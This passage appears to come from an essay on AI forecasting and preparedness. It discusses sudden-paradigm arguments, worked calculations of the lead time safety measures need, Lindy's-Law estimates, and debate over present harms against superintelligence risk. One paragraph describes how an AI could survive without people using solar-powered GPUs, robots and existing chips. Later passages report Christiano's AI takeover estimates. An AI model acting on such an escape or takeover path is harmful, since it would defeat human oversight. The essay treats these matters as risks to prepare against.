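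If he is right, there would be very little warning before superintelligence, even if the software is fifteen years away. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, where *AI 2027* assumed millions. This would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run. Before that first impressive result, the method would look like a minor academic field, much less useful than a chatbot. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train the AI, so inspecting the largest data centres would do little to stop it.

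Byrnes also thinks such an AI could survive without people after very little preparation. A 450-watt graphics card could run day and night without a power grid, using about seven ordinary solar panels and a large battery. The AI would still need robots good enough to repair things and, eventually, some way to make new chips. But if one card can run one AI, the chips already in homes and data centres would give it a very large workforce and years to rebuild.

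The first comment under Byrnes's post makes a good case for a slower arrival. Early versions of a new method are usually inefficient, and developers would probably combine them with language models. The commenter expects that someone with a much larger cluster would train a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. That would give people at least some warning.

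But a less efficient method need not take much longer to become dangerous. The commenter imagines early versions that need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime of thinking. On Carlsmith's central estimate, that is about 10²⁷ FLOP, perhaps twice what the largest training run had used by the end of 2025. The data centres built for language models could already supply that much compute.

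Some of Byrnes's other expectations have held up poorly. He thought language models would remain ordinary research tools, like search engines and programming software, and he said the Riemann hypothesis might stay unsolved for a long time even if it had a simple proof. Seventeen months later, Claude helped prove it. This is evidence that language models can go further than he thought, but it doesn't refute his argument from the brain. If anything, AI that good at mathematics could help somebody find the missing method sooner.

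### Lead time and the early tail

Safety measures take time to prepare. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within five years, by the end of 2031, and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2050. Suppose also that an international inspection system would take ten years to set up. If work on the system began at the end of 2040, ten years before the forecaster's median date, her forecast would imply a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives before the system is ready.

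If she spreads the remaining 40% evenly over the years from 2032 to 2050, each year gets about 2.1%.

| Work starts at the end of | System ready at the end of | Chance that superintelligence arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2036 | 21% |
| 2031 | 2041 | 31% |
| 2040 | 2050 | 50% |

Ana should therefore start now, unless the work is very expensive or unlikely to help. The system would still be no use if superintelligence arrived within five years, so she also needs something faster. If a cruder measure took two years, and she also spread the 10% probability for those first five years evenly, the chance of the measure coming too late would be only 4%.

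Another forecaster, Ben, has the same median but gives only a 1% chance of arrival by 2040. He could start in 2030 and have a 1% chance of being too late. Clara's median is 2070, but she agrees with Ana about the next fifteen years, so she has nearly as much reason as Ana to start now. When to start depends on how much probability a forecast puts on the early years (its early tail), which can't be inferred from the median.

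Ana can also estimate the expected loss of life from a year of delay. If she starts at the end of 2027 instead of 2026, the system won't be in place in 2037, when superintelligence has a 2.1% chance of arriving. Suppose the system would reduce the chance that superintelligence kills everyone from 20% to 10%. The expected loss is then 0.021 × 0.1 × 8.3 billion, or about 17 million lives. If the system reduced the risk by only one part in ten thousand, the expected loss would be about 17,000 lives, and the same effort might save more people elsewhere. So the case for starting early depends on how much the work would reduce the risk, as well as on the chance that superintelligence arrives early.

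One reason to wait is that people will later know more about what they are preparing for. A system for inspecting large data centres would be mostly wasted if Byrnes is right about gaming cards. This is a better reason to delay some expensive, specialised measures than to delay research, which is how people find out what to prepare for.

Someone who is sure that AI needs a breakthrough still can't assume that the early tail is small. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If a years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance that the next one takes more than t years is

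a ÷ (a + t)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the rule gives a chance of 3 ÷ (9 + 3), or 25%, that the next idea of that importance arrives within three years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within a little over five years. Even if the missing idea is as basic as the neural network, which is about seventy years old, the rule gives a one-in-eight chance that it arrives within ten years.

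The rule is crude, since it uses only the date of one invention. A breakthrough also isn't yet a superintelligence, and if AI needs many breakthroughs in sequence, as Newport thinks, an early arrival is much less likely. But AI has far more researchers and chips than it had in 2017. Astral Codex Ten points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which developers wouldn't have to repeat.

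A forecast as low as 0.4% would justify waiting if it were certain to be sound. Suppose someone is 90% sure of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's calculation, but thinks the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 30% if they have made a serious mistake. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.4%

If superintelligence seems far off, nearly all of the near-term risk from it comes from the possibility that this judgment is wrong. According to the essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a technology that humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk even if it has only a 1% chance of arriving within a decade. Yoshua Bengio likewise argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that, with so much at stake, people need very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

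### Present harms or superintelligence first?

Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their limited time and money on harms more urgent than superintelligence, which seemed remote enough to leave "plenty of time". It accepted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous and that people will eventually have to deal with the risk. It said research on why present systems do things their developers didn't intend should continue and might also provide clues about later systems.

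There are good reasons to put present harms first. They have known victims, and researchers can usually find out whether a remedy works, whereas nobody can test a remedy on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. The research on existential risk is also uneven. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold claims that the papers often failed to support. Policymakers have good reason to want better evidence before moving money away from people who need help now, although a poorly supported claim can still be true, and many of the most detailed forecasts have appeared outside peer-reviewed journals.

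The weak point is the claim about time. Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Sixteen months later, METR judged that AI was the main reason the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. Sceptics dispute how much of the speedup came from AI, but hardly anyone could now say that there is no evidence. By Brookings' own reasoning, superintelligence should therefore become a higher priority.

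In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project argues against setting aside some risks as "speculative" and against putting off preparation because a risk isn't immediate enough.

Christiano made the most urgent case in Toronto in November 2026, when he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Wells, he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and said the risk would remain exceptionally high even if governments slowed it sharply. Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if there was no slowdown. A steady risk of 10% a year would come to only 27% over three years, so much of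 his concern must be about full-speed development or the later years.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, spoke at the same event. According to Field, Hinton considers superintelligence closer than he had ever believed and compares people supervising it to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

These probabilities are personal judgements, and Christiano has been wrong about dates before. For example, he expected self-driving taxis to spread much sooner than they did. He also recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though his warning doesn't make the company look good. But even if the true risk over three years were 5%, a tenth of his estimate, it would still be far too high to leave until later.

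In the short term, he worries most about AI doing more and more AI research, as he explains in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He therefore considers it urgent to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away.

Christiano thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and then held it back for safety reasons, someone might well steal the system or the methods behind it. Better security takes time to build, so a company that starts work on it only after developing a dangerous system may find it too risky to slow down. He wants AI companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

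Someone who cares mostly about present harms can support much of this. Tighter security at AI companies would also make it harder for criminals to steal models, and stricter testing rules might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Newport wants governments to intervene against OpenAI and Anthropic even though he thinks neither can build a superintelligence. The two sides disagree more about a pause, which would also delay useful products, and about how many researchers should work on controlling AI that nobody has built yet.
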